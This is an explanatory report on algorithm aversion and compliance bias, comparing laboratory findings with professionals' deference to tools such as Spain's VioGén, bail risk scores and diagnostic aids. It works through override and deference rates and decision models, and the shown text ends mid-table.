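# Algorithm aversion and compliance bias in professional judgment: how the two findings fit together

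## Two findings that seem to contradict each other

Many professionals now consult an algorithm's output when they decide cases. A police officer may see a risk score for a woman who has reported her former partner, and a judge may see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to return to court. The professional still makes the final decision, and can err by ignoring a good algorithm, which wastes it, or by following it blindly, which offers no protection when it is wrong. Researchers in psychology, economics and public administration have studied which of these errors people make, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

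In the laboratory, people seem to abandon algorithms too readily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet money on it than participants who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. At work, people seem to do the opposite. Police in most of Spain use VioGén, a system that assigns a risk level to domestic violence cases based on the answers to 35 questions. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), but a 2014 study found that they accepted it about 95% of the time, as reported in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

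### The terms

The word "algorithm" is used broadly in this literature. Dietvorst and colleagues apply it to any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a procedure that takes inputs, performs computations and generates an output such as a probability or a recommendation. In this report, it means any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a prediction or a recommendation from data. This includes both a parole board's paper tally of favourable facts about a prisoner and a machine-learning model.

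A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, whereas a recommendation is advice on what to do about it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* gives an example from lending, in which an algorithm estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay, the firm recommends refusing applicants who don't meet some threshold, and an employee often makes the final decision. Because predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, it is easy to mistake the recommendation's effect for the prediction's. Albright separated them in bail decisions, where the recommendations changed while the predictions stayed the same, and found that the recommendations themselves affect judges' decisions.

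An override is a final decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation in a particular case, and a default is the decision that takes effect if the professional does nothing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an example of both at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether a report of possible maltreatment should lead to an investigation, and a tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's removal from home reaches 18, the case carries the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval, so investigation is in effect the default and declining is an override.

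Overriding an algorithm sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But in Allegheny County, where a technical fault produced some wrong scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

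Algorithm aversion has no settled definition. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen definitions from the literature. Some scholars use the term for any dislike of algorithms, while others reserve it for cases in which the algorithm is recognisably better. Filiz and colleagues use the stricter definition. In their experiment, participants chose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance, and earned €4 if the service succeeded. Anyone who chose the expert knowingly gave up expected earnings.

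This report uses "algorithm aversion" in the strict sense of choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is known or shown to be at least as accurate. An admissions officer shows algorithm aversion if she keeps ranking applicants herself after learning that a formula predicts their success better. A caseworker's distrust of an untested tool doesn't count, because the tool's accuracy hasn't been established. The distinction also matters for reading the 2015 experiments, which are about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore remarked in 2019 that other researchers cite these experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general.

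Logg and her co-authors popularised the opposite term, algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that people often show more confidence in such advice despite having little insight into how the algorithm works. A property valuer would show appreciation if she moved her estimate further towards a model's figure than towards the same figure from a colleague. On the definitions used here, appreciation is not the exact opposite of aversion, although Sunstein and Gaffe call it that. Appreciation concerns the supposed source of advice, whereas aversion concerns a choice made in the face of evidence about accuracy. The same person could therefore show appreciation before any errors come to light and aversion afterwards.

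Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation that is wrong (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). A doctor makes a commission error by ordering an invasive test because of a mistaken alert, despite contrary signs in the patient's record, and an omission error by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it.

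Compliance bias here means following a recommendation more often than its evidential value warrants, because overruling it has, or seems to have, greater drawbacks than following it. For example, a doctor may order a test she thinks is needless because she fears going against the algorithm's advice and missing a diagnosis. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) uses a similar example to argue that a recommendation can change what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe.

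"Compliance bias" is not a standard term in research on algorithms, and other fields use it or similar terms differently. The Catalog of Bias' *Compliance bias* explains that David Sackett used the term in 1979 for the distortion in clinical trials that arises when patients who keep to a treatment differ from those who do not. Researchers on alarms use "compliance" for the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and "reliance" for the tendency to hold back while no alert has sounded. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether the two are independent.

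Automation bias and compliance bias overlap, but automation bias describes an error and compliance bias describes a motive. A doctor who follows a wrong alert may have failed to look at the record, may have trusted the software over their own judgment, or may have wanted protection from blame if things went badly. All three count as automation bias, but only the last is also compliance bias. A doctor who follows an alert to avoid blame shows compliance bias even if the alert is right. This makes compliance bias much harder to observe, because a file shows that an officer kept a score but not why, or whether the officer suppressed any doubts.

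### Where the two lines of research began

Research on algorithm aversion grew out of an old dispute in psychology about prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois, in which he counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method had equalled or beaten the human judges in every one.

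Grove and Meehl then reported on 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a difference only if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The result is more striking because the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. The evidence is solid but the margin is modest, since a formula usually matches the professional or does somewhat better.

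Most practitioners carried on as before. Grove and Meehl suggested reasons including fear of losing work, injured professional pride and a feeling that formulas dehumanise clients, but they mainly blamed poor scientific training. These were conjectures, and both men strongly favoured the formula. Dietvorst and colleagues later objected that most writing on the subject rested on anecdote. They proposed that people forgive human errors more easily than an algorithm's, which an experiment could test. They suggested that a driver whose own choice of route makes him 20 minutes late will shrug it off, but if his satnav makes the same mistake he will hesitate to use it again.

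Research on automation bias started from the opposite worry. Flight computers had taken over much of the route calculation and fault detection, and psychologists working with NASA asked whether crews still checked the computers' output. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. They described the problem as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut used instead of carefully looking for and assessing information.

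A companion experiment with 80 students shows how strong the effect can be. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gave half of them an aid that announced events on their instruments, and warned them that the aid could fail while the instruments were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Although the aid led to new errors, students who had it handled roughly 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for students without it. This is a reason to be cautious about treating every sign of deference as a failure.

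Later work outside aviation has produced mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert when other evidence contradicts it, so their result is compatible with people deferring too much to both.

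### What a real contradiction would require

The two findings would contradict each other if the same people, doing the same task and judged by the same measure, both rejected an algorithm they knew to be better and followed it more than its accuracy justified. The evidence so far comes from different people, doing different tasks and judged by different measures.

The two findings involve different people and different measures. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited participants in a university laboratory and online, while VioGén's users are serving police officers. Those participants made one choice that bound them for a whole series of forecasts, whereas the Spanish figure is a share of individual scores, including every case where the officer agreed with the score anyway.

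De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth. Research on aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster will make mistakes. This difference in tasks is helpful, but it cannot reconcile the two findings alone, because VioGén also forecasts behaviour, the risk of a future attack, and officers still accept its score.

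Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to a direct comparison. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials.

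The 45% figure may be weaker evidence of aversion than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. The count also seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. With five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of rounds, 702 people would produce about 1,580 trials in total, close to the 1,592 the study counts. If agreeing rounds were included, a participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

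Even the same people and the same task, then, do not guarantee a fair comparison. There are seven candidate explanations for the gap between the laboratory and the police station, and several could be true together:

- The studies may measure different things, such as a single choice about whether to use an algorithm and the share of its recommendations that professionals overrule.
- The recommendation may be the default, so that following it takes no effort and overruling it takes some.
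- Participants in experiments may see the algorithm's errors at once, while professionals see them late or never.
- An institution may stand behind the recommendation, which changes what a professional risks by departing from it.
- People may treat advice they asked for differently from advice that an employer imposes on them.
- Professionals may follow the algorithm because its advice is good.
- They may not have the time to check it.

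## What adoption choices, advice-taking and override rates each measure

Studies of algorithm aversion and studies of professional overrides both tend to report a single percentage, but the percentages measure different things. Comparing them requires knowing what was counted in each case and out of what total.

### Choosing a forecaster and moving towards advice

In an adoption choice, a person decides in advance whether to use an algorithm, usually for a whole set of cases. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 403 participants estimated how a US state ranked for departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data on the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Some chose between a statistical model's estimate and their own, and others between the model's and another participant's. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly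 when the alternative was their own estimate. An adoption choice can therefore reflect confidence in oneself as well as distrust of algorithms, and it doesn't show what the person would do with advice on a particular case.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In another of their experiments, Logg and her co-authors asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 and then settled on 153 moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight on advice was 0.5. Someone who moved only to 149 would score 0.3. The average was 0.45 among participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people.

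These results show that people appreciated the algorithm but made too little use of it. According to Logg and colleagues, a person who receives one randomly chosen person's estimate should generally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5, but people usually give such advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35. The advice in this experiment should have received more than 0.5, because it was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was only a pound off the correct answer.

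Many professional decisions are yes or no, such as whether to investigate a report. For these decisions, the weight of advice is undefined when the first judgment already matches the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. In the remaining cases it is 1 if the person switches to the advice and 0 if they don't, so its average is the share of those cases in which the person switched. This share, called the deference rate, is the closest thing to a common measure for the laboratory and the workplace.

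### What an override rate leaves out

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on an AI as the probability that they choose its recommendation, given that it differs from their own:

deference rate = P(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgment)

Advice-taking measures leave out cases where the person and the AI already agree, because the final decision would be the same whether the person followed the AI or ignored it. The override rate includes those cases because it is the share of all recommendations that the professional overrules.

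An override rate alone doesn't show how often someone follows recommendations they disagree with. An officer who receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50 has an override rate of 5%. If she would have decided differently on her own in 60 cases, she followed the recommendation in 10 of them, a deference rate of 17%. If she would have decided differently in 300 cases, she followed the recommendation in 250 of them, a deference rate of 83%.

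The deference rate here is the share of her disagreements with the recommendation in which she follows it anyway. If she never overrides a recommendation she would have made herself, 50 overrides in 1,000 cases could mean a deference rate anywhere from zero, if those 50 were her only disagreements, to 95%, if she disagreed every time. The Spanish acceptance rate of about 95% is consistent with the same range. The officers may have nearly always agreed with the score, or they may have often had doubts and suppressed them.

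### When giving way is a mistake

Giving way is a bias only if the tool's recommendation was no more likely to be right than the officer's own judgment in those cases. Suppose that each decision is a yes or no, and that the tool was right in 200 of the 250 cases where she gave way. Her own judgment would have been right in the other 50, so giving way led to 150 more correct decisions. If the tool was right in only 100 cases, her own judgment would have been right in 150, and giving way led to 50 fewer correct decisions. Her deference rate is 83% in both versions. Even the second version would not prove compliance bias, because she may have sincerely overrated the tool.

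Accepting advice can also be the right decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applications that contain identical information. An AI predicts that both applicants will repay, and one of them defaults. If we judge the lender's reliance by the outcome, accepting the prediction was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although the lender could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the human, given what was known at the time. Even the best forecasts of future violence will often be wrong, so a list of mistaken risk scores that officers accepted does not by itself show that the officers should have overruled them.

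A person can also follow an algorithm about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. The override rate was close to the AI's 25% error rate, but 20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points were overrides of correct advice and only 9.7 were overrides of wrong advice. Participants thus distinguished poorly between the two, rejecting 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Changing the interface mainly changed how often they followed the advice. With one version they accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice; with another they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%.

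Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss caused by following an AI too much or too little and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They applied this distinction to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

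### How researchers recover the missing judgment

A workplace file normally holds the recommendation and the final decision, but rarely the decision the professional would have made alone, which is needed to calculate a deference rate. A manager who hires an applicant after a recommendation to hire may be complying, or may have meant to hire the applicant anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat this as a causal problem and describe a decision-maker by the choice she would make without a recommendation and by whether she would comply with one. Files also often lack the information needed to judge whether a decision was correct. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court.

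Researchers can record a professional's judgment before showing the advice, but this can change the behaviour under study. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to follow mistaken AI recommendations. Experts who decided first also made less use of advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Such experiments may therefore understate how much people defer at work, where the recommendation often arrives with the file. However, in an experiment on predicting rearrest, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted first and people who saw the algorithm's prediction at once. This only partly resolves the concern, because deference could change while accuracy stayed level.

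Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising who sees the advice. Suppose 40% of officers working without a tool would disagree with its recommendation in a case, and only 10% of officers who see the recommendation decide against it. The advice has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, which implies a deference rate of 75%. This rate describes the group, not any one officer. It assumes that seeing the recommendation pushes nobody away from the recommended action, which McLaughlin and Spiess state explicitly in their model.

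Randomised trials are possible in real institutions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge deciding on release received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops a way to compare the judge alone, the judge with recommendations and the algorithm alone, and applies it to a trial of a pretrial risk tool. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, so a judge who always followed it would have made worse decisions.

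In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues used both methods to reanalyse ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Some participants were dermatologists or endoscopists, but most were lay people. Participants disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, an overall deference rate of roughly 29%. The AI was right in about 60% of the disagreements, so they would have done better to defer more often. This underuse of good advice isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because people discount human advice too.

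### Counting both errors in the same people

When researchers know the right answer, they can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, but the definitions vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts acceptance of wrong advice only if the person's first decision was right and they then changed it. It counts rejection of right advice only if the first decision was wrong and the person kept it. The stricter definition is better here because someone who would have made the same mistake alone was not misled by the advice.

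Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with the public shows how much the total matters. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether participants read that its source was well tested or still in training. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

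Kahn and colleagues counted switching to wrong AI advice as automation bias and failing to switch to right AI advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected right advice in about 45%. Each percentage is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong (1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets).

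On these figures, rejecting good advice looks five times as common as following bad advice among the public, and more than ten times as common among the cadets. But only about half of the advice was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and task skill, the estimated rates of following it were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. A similar correction makes the aversion figure implausible, because the public's 718 supposed rejections would come from roughly 800 pieces of right advice, a rejection rate of nine in ten. This strengthens the suspicion that the count includes people who were right from the start, and makes it a poor basis for the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

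The difference between the two groups in following wrong advice is better supported, because it remained after adjustment for the cadets' greater skill at the task. The cadets got 77% correct in the practice rounds and the public got 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often when they read that the source was well tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between sources.

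Physicians made both kinds of error in a Swedish experiment on ear infections, where the counts are clearer. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 181 primary care physicians and 78 medical students. Participants diagnosed each eardrum as normal, as having fluid behind it, or as acutely infected. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities attributed to an AI. The researchers had made these up to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The table covers all decisions by physicians and students combined.

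| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Decisions | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 148 | 174 |
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 44 | 411 |

Participants gave way in about half of their disagreements with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When their diagnosis was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they kept their diagnosis 49% of the time. When their diagnosis was right and the advice was wrong, they abandoned it 54% of the time. The first error made up 13.7% of all decisions and the second only 3.2%, because the AI was usually right and participants had many more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The gap between those two shares therefore doesn't show that participants were more stubborn than gullible.

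These rates are approximate. In 9% of the cases where the participant and the AI had both been right, the participant still changed to a wrong diagnosis, so some changes were not the result of following advice. There were three possible diagnoses, so a participant who abandoned the right one may not have adopted the AI's. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder, since participants had diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time without help, against 67% for the rest. Among physicians with at least 11 years' experience, accuracy on those three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, about as large a fall as among the students. This suggests that the wrong advice misled the most experienced physicians too, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that it did not.

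### How much of the contradiction remains

Part of the apparent contradiction between the two findings comes from comparing different measures. A person who would choose not to use an algorithm may still rarely override it when an employer requires its use, because they may agree with most of its recommendations. A low override rate is therefore not evidence against the experiments on aversion.

The deference rates from experiments allow a rough test of how far this goes. An officer who deferred in 29% of disagreements, the average in the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, would have a 5% override rate only if she disagreed with about 7% of recommendations. At the Swedish rate of about one half, she would have to disagree with about 10%. Yet in the ten datasets, people working alone disagreed with the AI in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If officers disagreed that often,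 a 5% override rate would mean that they deferred in 77% to 90% of disagreements.

So either professionals agree with their tools much more often than participants in experiments do, or they defer to them much more often when they disagree. Close agreement is plausible where the professional and the tool work from the same few facts, and it would leave little deference to explain. If professionals do defer more often, the reason could be that the tool's recommendation is the default, or it could be fear of blame, lack of time or the quality of the advice. We can't tell which from override rates alone.

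## Models of why a professional may follow advice they doubt

Two mathematical models help explain why professionals might defer to a tool more than its accuracy deserves. In the first, overruling the tool has a downside of its own, so a professional can doubt a recommendation and follow it anyway. In the second, professionals want only to decide correctly, but they never learn how some of their cases turned out, so they can misjudge how good the tool is. The difference matters here because distrust of an algorithm is a belief, and only the second model attributes deference to what professionals believe about the tool.

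### An extra loss for being wrong against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by McLaughlin and Spiess, describes a choice between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a judge must either detain a defendant before trial (safe) or release him (risky). Release is better if he will return to court and commit no crime; otherwise, detention is better. The judge and the algorithmic tool both have his criminal record, but each also has information the other lacks. The judge hears him answer questions in court, and the tool draws on patterns in a large database of past defendants.

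The tool turns its information into a recommendation. The judge combines this with what she knows, estimates the probability p that the defendant would offend or fail to appear if released, and decides. The loss is c₁ if she detains a defendant needlessly and c₂ if she releases one who then offends or fails to appear. The expected loss is p × c₂ if she releases him and (1 − p) × c₁ if she detains him, so without a recommendation she releases him when p is no higher than c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂).

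McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss, which the judge feels but which does not count as a loss to society. She bears it only if she went against the recommendation and turned out to be wrong. It is e₂ if she released a defendant against advice to detain him and he offended. It is e₁ if she detained him against advice to release him and he would have behaved. These extra losses change the highest risk at which she will release someone:

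| Tool's recommendation | Highest risk at which she releases | If all four losses equal 1 |
|---|---|---:|
| None | c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂) | 1/2 |
| Detain (safe) | c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + e₂) | 1/3 |
| Release (risky) | (c₁ + e₁) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + e₁) | 2/3 |

When the judge's own estimate of the risk is between 1/3 and 2/3, she does whatever the tool recommends. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 0.40. With no recommendation, releasing him has an expected loss of 0.40 and detaining him 0.60, so she releases him. If the tool recommends detention, a release that ends badly has a loss of 2 instead of 1. The expected loss from releasing him rises to 0.80, which is more than the 0.60 from detaining him, so she detains him.

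The recommendation can also change her estimate of the risk, because it gives her some of the tool's information. This improves her decisions, whereas the change in threshold makes them worse by society's measure. The threshold change matters most in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure of the right answer expects no error, so she will overrule the tool however large the extra losses are.

### How distrust and compliance can coexist

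Now suppose that the judge distrusts the tool. When it recommends detention, a colleague who trusts it raises his estimate from 0.40 to 0.60, but she raises hers only to 0.42. Measured by the change in her estimate, she has nearly ignored the advice. But 0.42 is still above the 1/3 threshold for detention. Her expected loss is 0.84 if she releases the defendant and 0.58 if she detains him, so she detains him, and the court file looks the same as her colleague's.

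One can infer from McLaughlin and Spiess's model that the same person can show both algorithm aversion and compliance bias, though they do not draw this inference themselves. They assume that the judge interprets recommendations correctly, whereas a distrustful judge gives them too little weight. But the model's thresholds apply however she arrived at her estimate of the risk. Distrust limits how far a recommendation moves that estimate, while the extra loss changes how low the estimate must be before she will release someone.

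Distrust still affects some decisions. If the judge started at 0.25 and moved only to 0.27, she would release the defendant against the tool's advice. A more trusting colleague who moved from 0.25 to 0.45 would detain him. On this account, distrustful professionals overrule the tool when they are fairly confident and follow it when they are not.

The extra loss could also strengthen a distrustful judge's wish to avoid the tool. With the tool, she detains the defendant at an expected loss of 0.58, whereas she would have released him at an expected loss of 0.40 without it. She might therefore refuse the tool if asked in advance but comply with it once the court required its use. Without distrust, the extra loss would not lead to that refusal. A judge who accepted that the tool's errors were no more harmful than her own could follow it every time. She would then never incur the extra loss, and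 she would do no worse than when deciding alone.

A modest fear of overruling would probably not be enough to produce a deference rate of 77% to 90%, the possible range worked out earlier for Spanish police officers. Suppose that a judge learns nothing from the recommendation, that either error carries a loss of 1, and that her own estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an extra loss of 1 for wrongly overruling the tool, she follows a third of the recommendations she disagrees with. She would follow 77% of them only if the extra loss were nearly 7, and 90% only if it were 18. The extra loss needed could be smaller if her estimates were mostly near the middle or if the recommendation partly changed her mind.

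### Where the extra loss might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for the extra loss, one institutional and one psychological. The institutional reason is that a bad outcome can lead to an audit or a public backlash, and the professional's decision is harder to defend if it went against a recommendation. A doctor sued for malpractice needs to show that she followed accepted practice. A manager who hired someone unsuitable can explain the mistake more easily if every assessment of the applicant was favourable.

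This fear should be stronger when the tool recommends detention. If a judge releases a dangerous defendant against the tool's advice, the public may find out, but if she detains a harmless one against its advice, nobody learns that he would have behaved. So e₂ should be large and e₁ small, and judges should follow "detain" too often while feeling fairly free to overrule "release". An override rate that combines the two recommendations would obscure this difference.

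The psychological basis for this model is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommendation sets the reference point, so the judge compares each outcome with what would have happened if she had followed the tool. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the extra loss equals (λ − 1) times the ordinary cost of the error. The example with all losses equal to 1 therefore describes a judge for whom losses weigh twice as much as gains. She would feel the extra loss even if nobody knew that she had overruled the tool, so protecting professionals from blame should weaken the institutional motive but leave loss aversion unchanged.

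Concern for reputation can also lead professionals to overrule an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker whose employer is trying to judge his skill. If only highly skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would mark a worker as highly skilled. Less skilled workers therefore have a reason to override it too, even when their own information is less accurate than the algorithm's, and forecasts get worse. This happens more when the algorithm's forecasts are less certain. Whether overruling harms or helps a professional's reputation depends on how other people interpret it, which is a question for the experiments on blame.

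Some losses from overruling a tool do not depend on the outcome, such as the time it takes to write a justification or to get a supervisor's approval, as call workers in Allegheny County must. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a fixed loss shifts the thresholds in much the same way. But unlike an extra loss that applies only to errors, a large enough fixed loss will make a professional follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. Suppose that needless detention carries a loss of 1, and a judge is certain that a defendant is harmless. If the tool recommends detention, she will still detain him when overruling it carries a loss greater than 1.

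### When it helps to give no recommendation

A professional who follows a tool too readily wastes what she knows and it does not. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a simplified case in which the judge and the tool each see one number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant offends if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both errors cost 1, the judge's error rates work out as follows:

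| What the judge receives | Errors without extra losses | Errors with extra losses of 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Detain" or "release" | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| "Detain", "release" or no recommendation | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Here the tool halves the judge's errors, and the extra losses reduce that gain only slightly. But if the extra losses grew without limit, she would always follow the tool and would again be wrong in 25% of cases. With a less informative tool, the harm from the extra losses can outweigh the tool's benefit. For example, if the tool tossed a coin, a judge without extra losses would ignore it, but one with extra losses of 1 would follow it whenever she put the risk between 1/3 and 2/3.

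In the last row of the table, the tool gives no recommendation when its number falls in the middle third of the range. The judge can still infer that the tool's estimate of risk is neither high nor low. She can also use her own information freely, because she has no recommendation to go against. That freedom helps only if she would otherwise bear extra losses, which is why withholding the recommendation reduces error by 4.9 percentage points when there are extra losses and by 4.2 when there are none.

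Withholding a risk score can help even when the judge would otherwise see it in full. A score close to the point where detention becomes the better choice is of little use in deciding what to do. But if it is just above that point, she may take it as a recommendation to detain and face the full extra loss if she releases the defendant. Hiding only these borderline scores therefore removes little useful information and can improve her decisions. A judge without extra losses could only do worse, because she would just have less information. The model also implies that a judge who already sees the full score gains nothing from an explicit recommendation, which can only distort her choice.

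Designers could instead make the tool give the recommendation that people find hardest to overrule less often. If judges are afraid to release anyone against advice, the tool should recommend detention only at a higher risk than it otherwise would. The best advice may therefore differ from the decision the tool would make on its own. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about sequences of decisions.

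All this assumes that the judge and the designer agree on how bad each error is. If they don't, pressure to follow the tool might improve decisions, for example by making a judge who cares too little about crimes by released defendants afraid to overrule a recommendation to detain.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision. Others received it on only some decisions, chosen at random so that the advice was equally good in both groups. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes abstained, while those who did not tended to accept less.

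The experiment suggests that withholding some recommendations could make confident professionals follow the remaining ones more often. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a reduction in the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment, an effort that McLaughlin and Spiess's model leaves out. The experiment doesn't test whether withholding recommendations relieves a fear of overruling advice, because no institution backed the advice.

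### Learning from some outcomes and not others

A professional may also follow a poor tool, or keep overruling a good one, because she can't tell how good it is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model someone who supervises a machine over many cases, such as a doctor who decides which patients should have a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is more or less accurate than she is. She always makes the choice that seems best for each patient, and updates her view of the machine when she finds out whether it was right.

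She finds out only if she does the biopsy:

| Machine's recommendation | If she follows it | If she overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | She learns whether it was right | She learns nothing |
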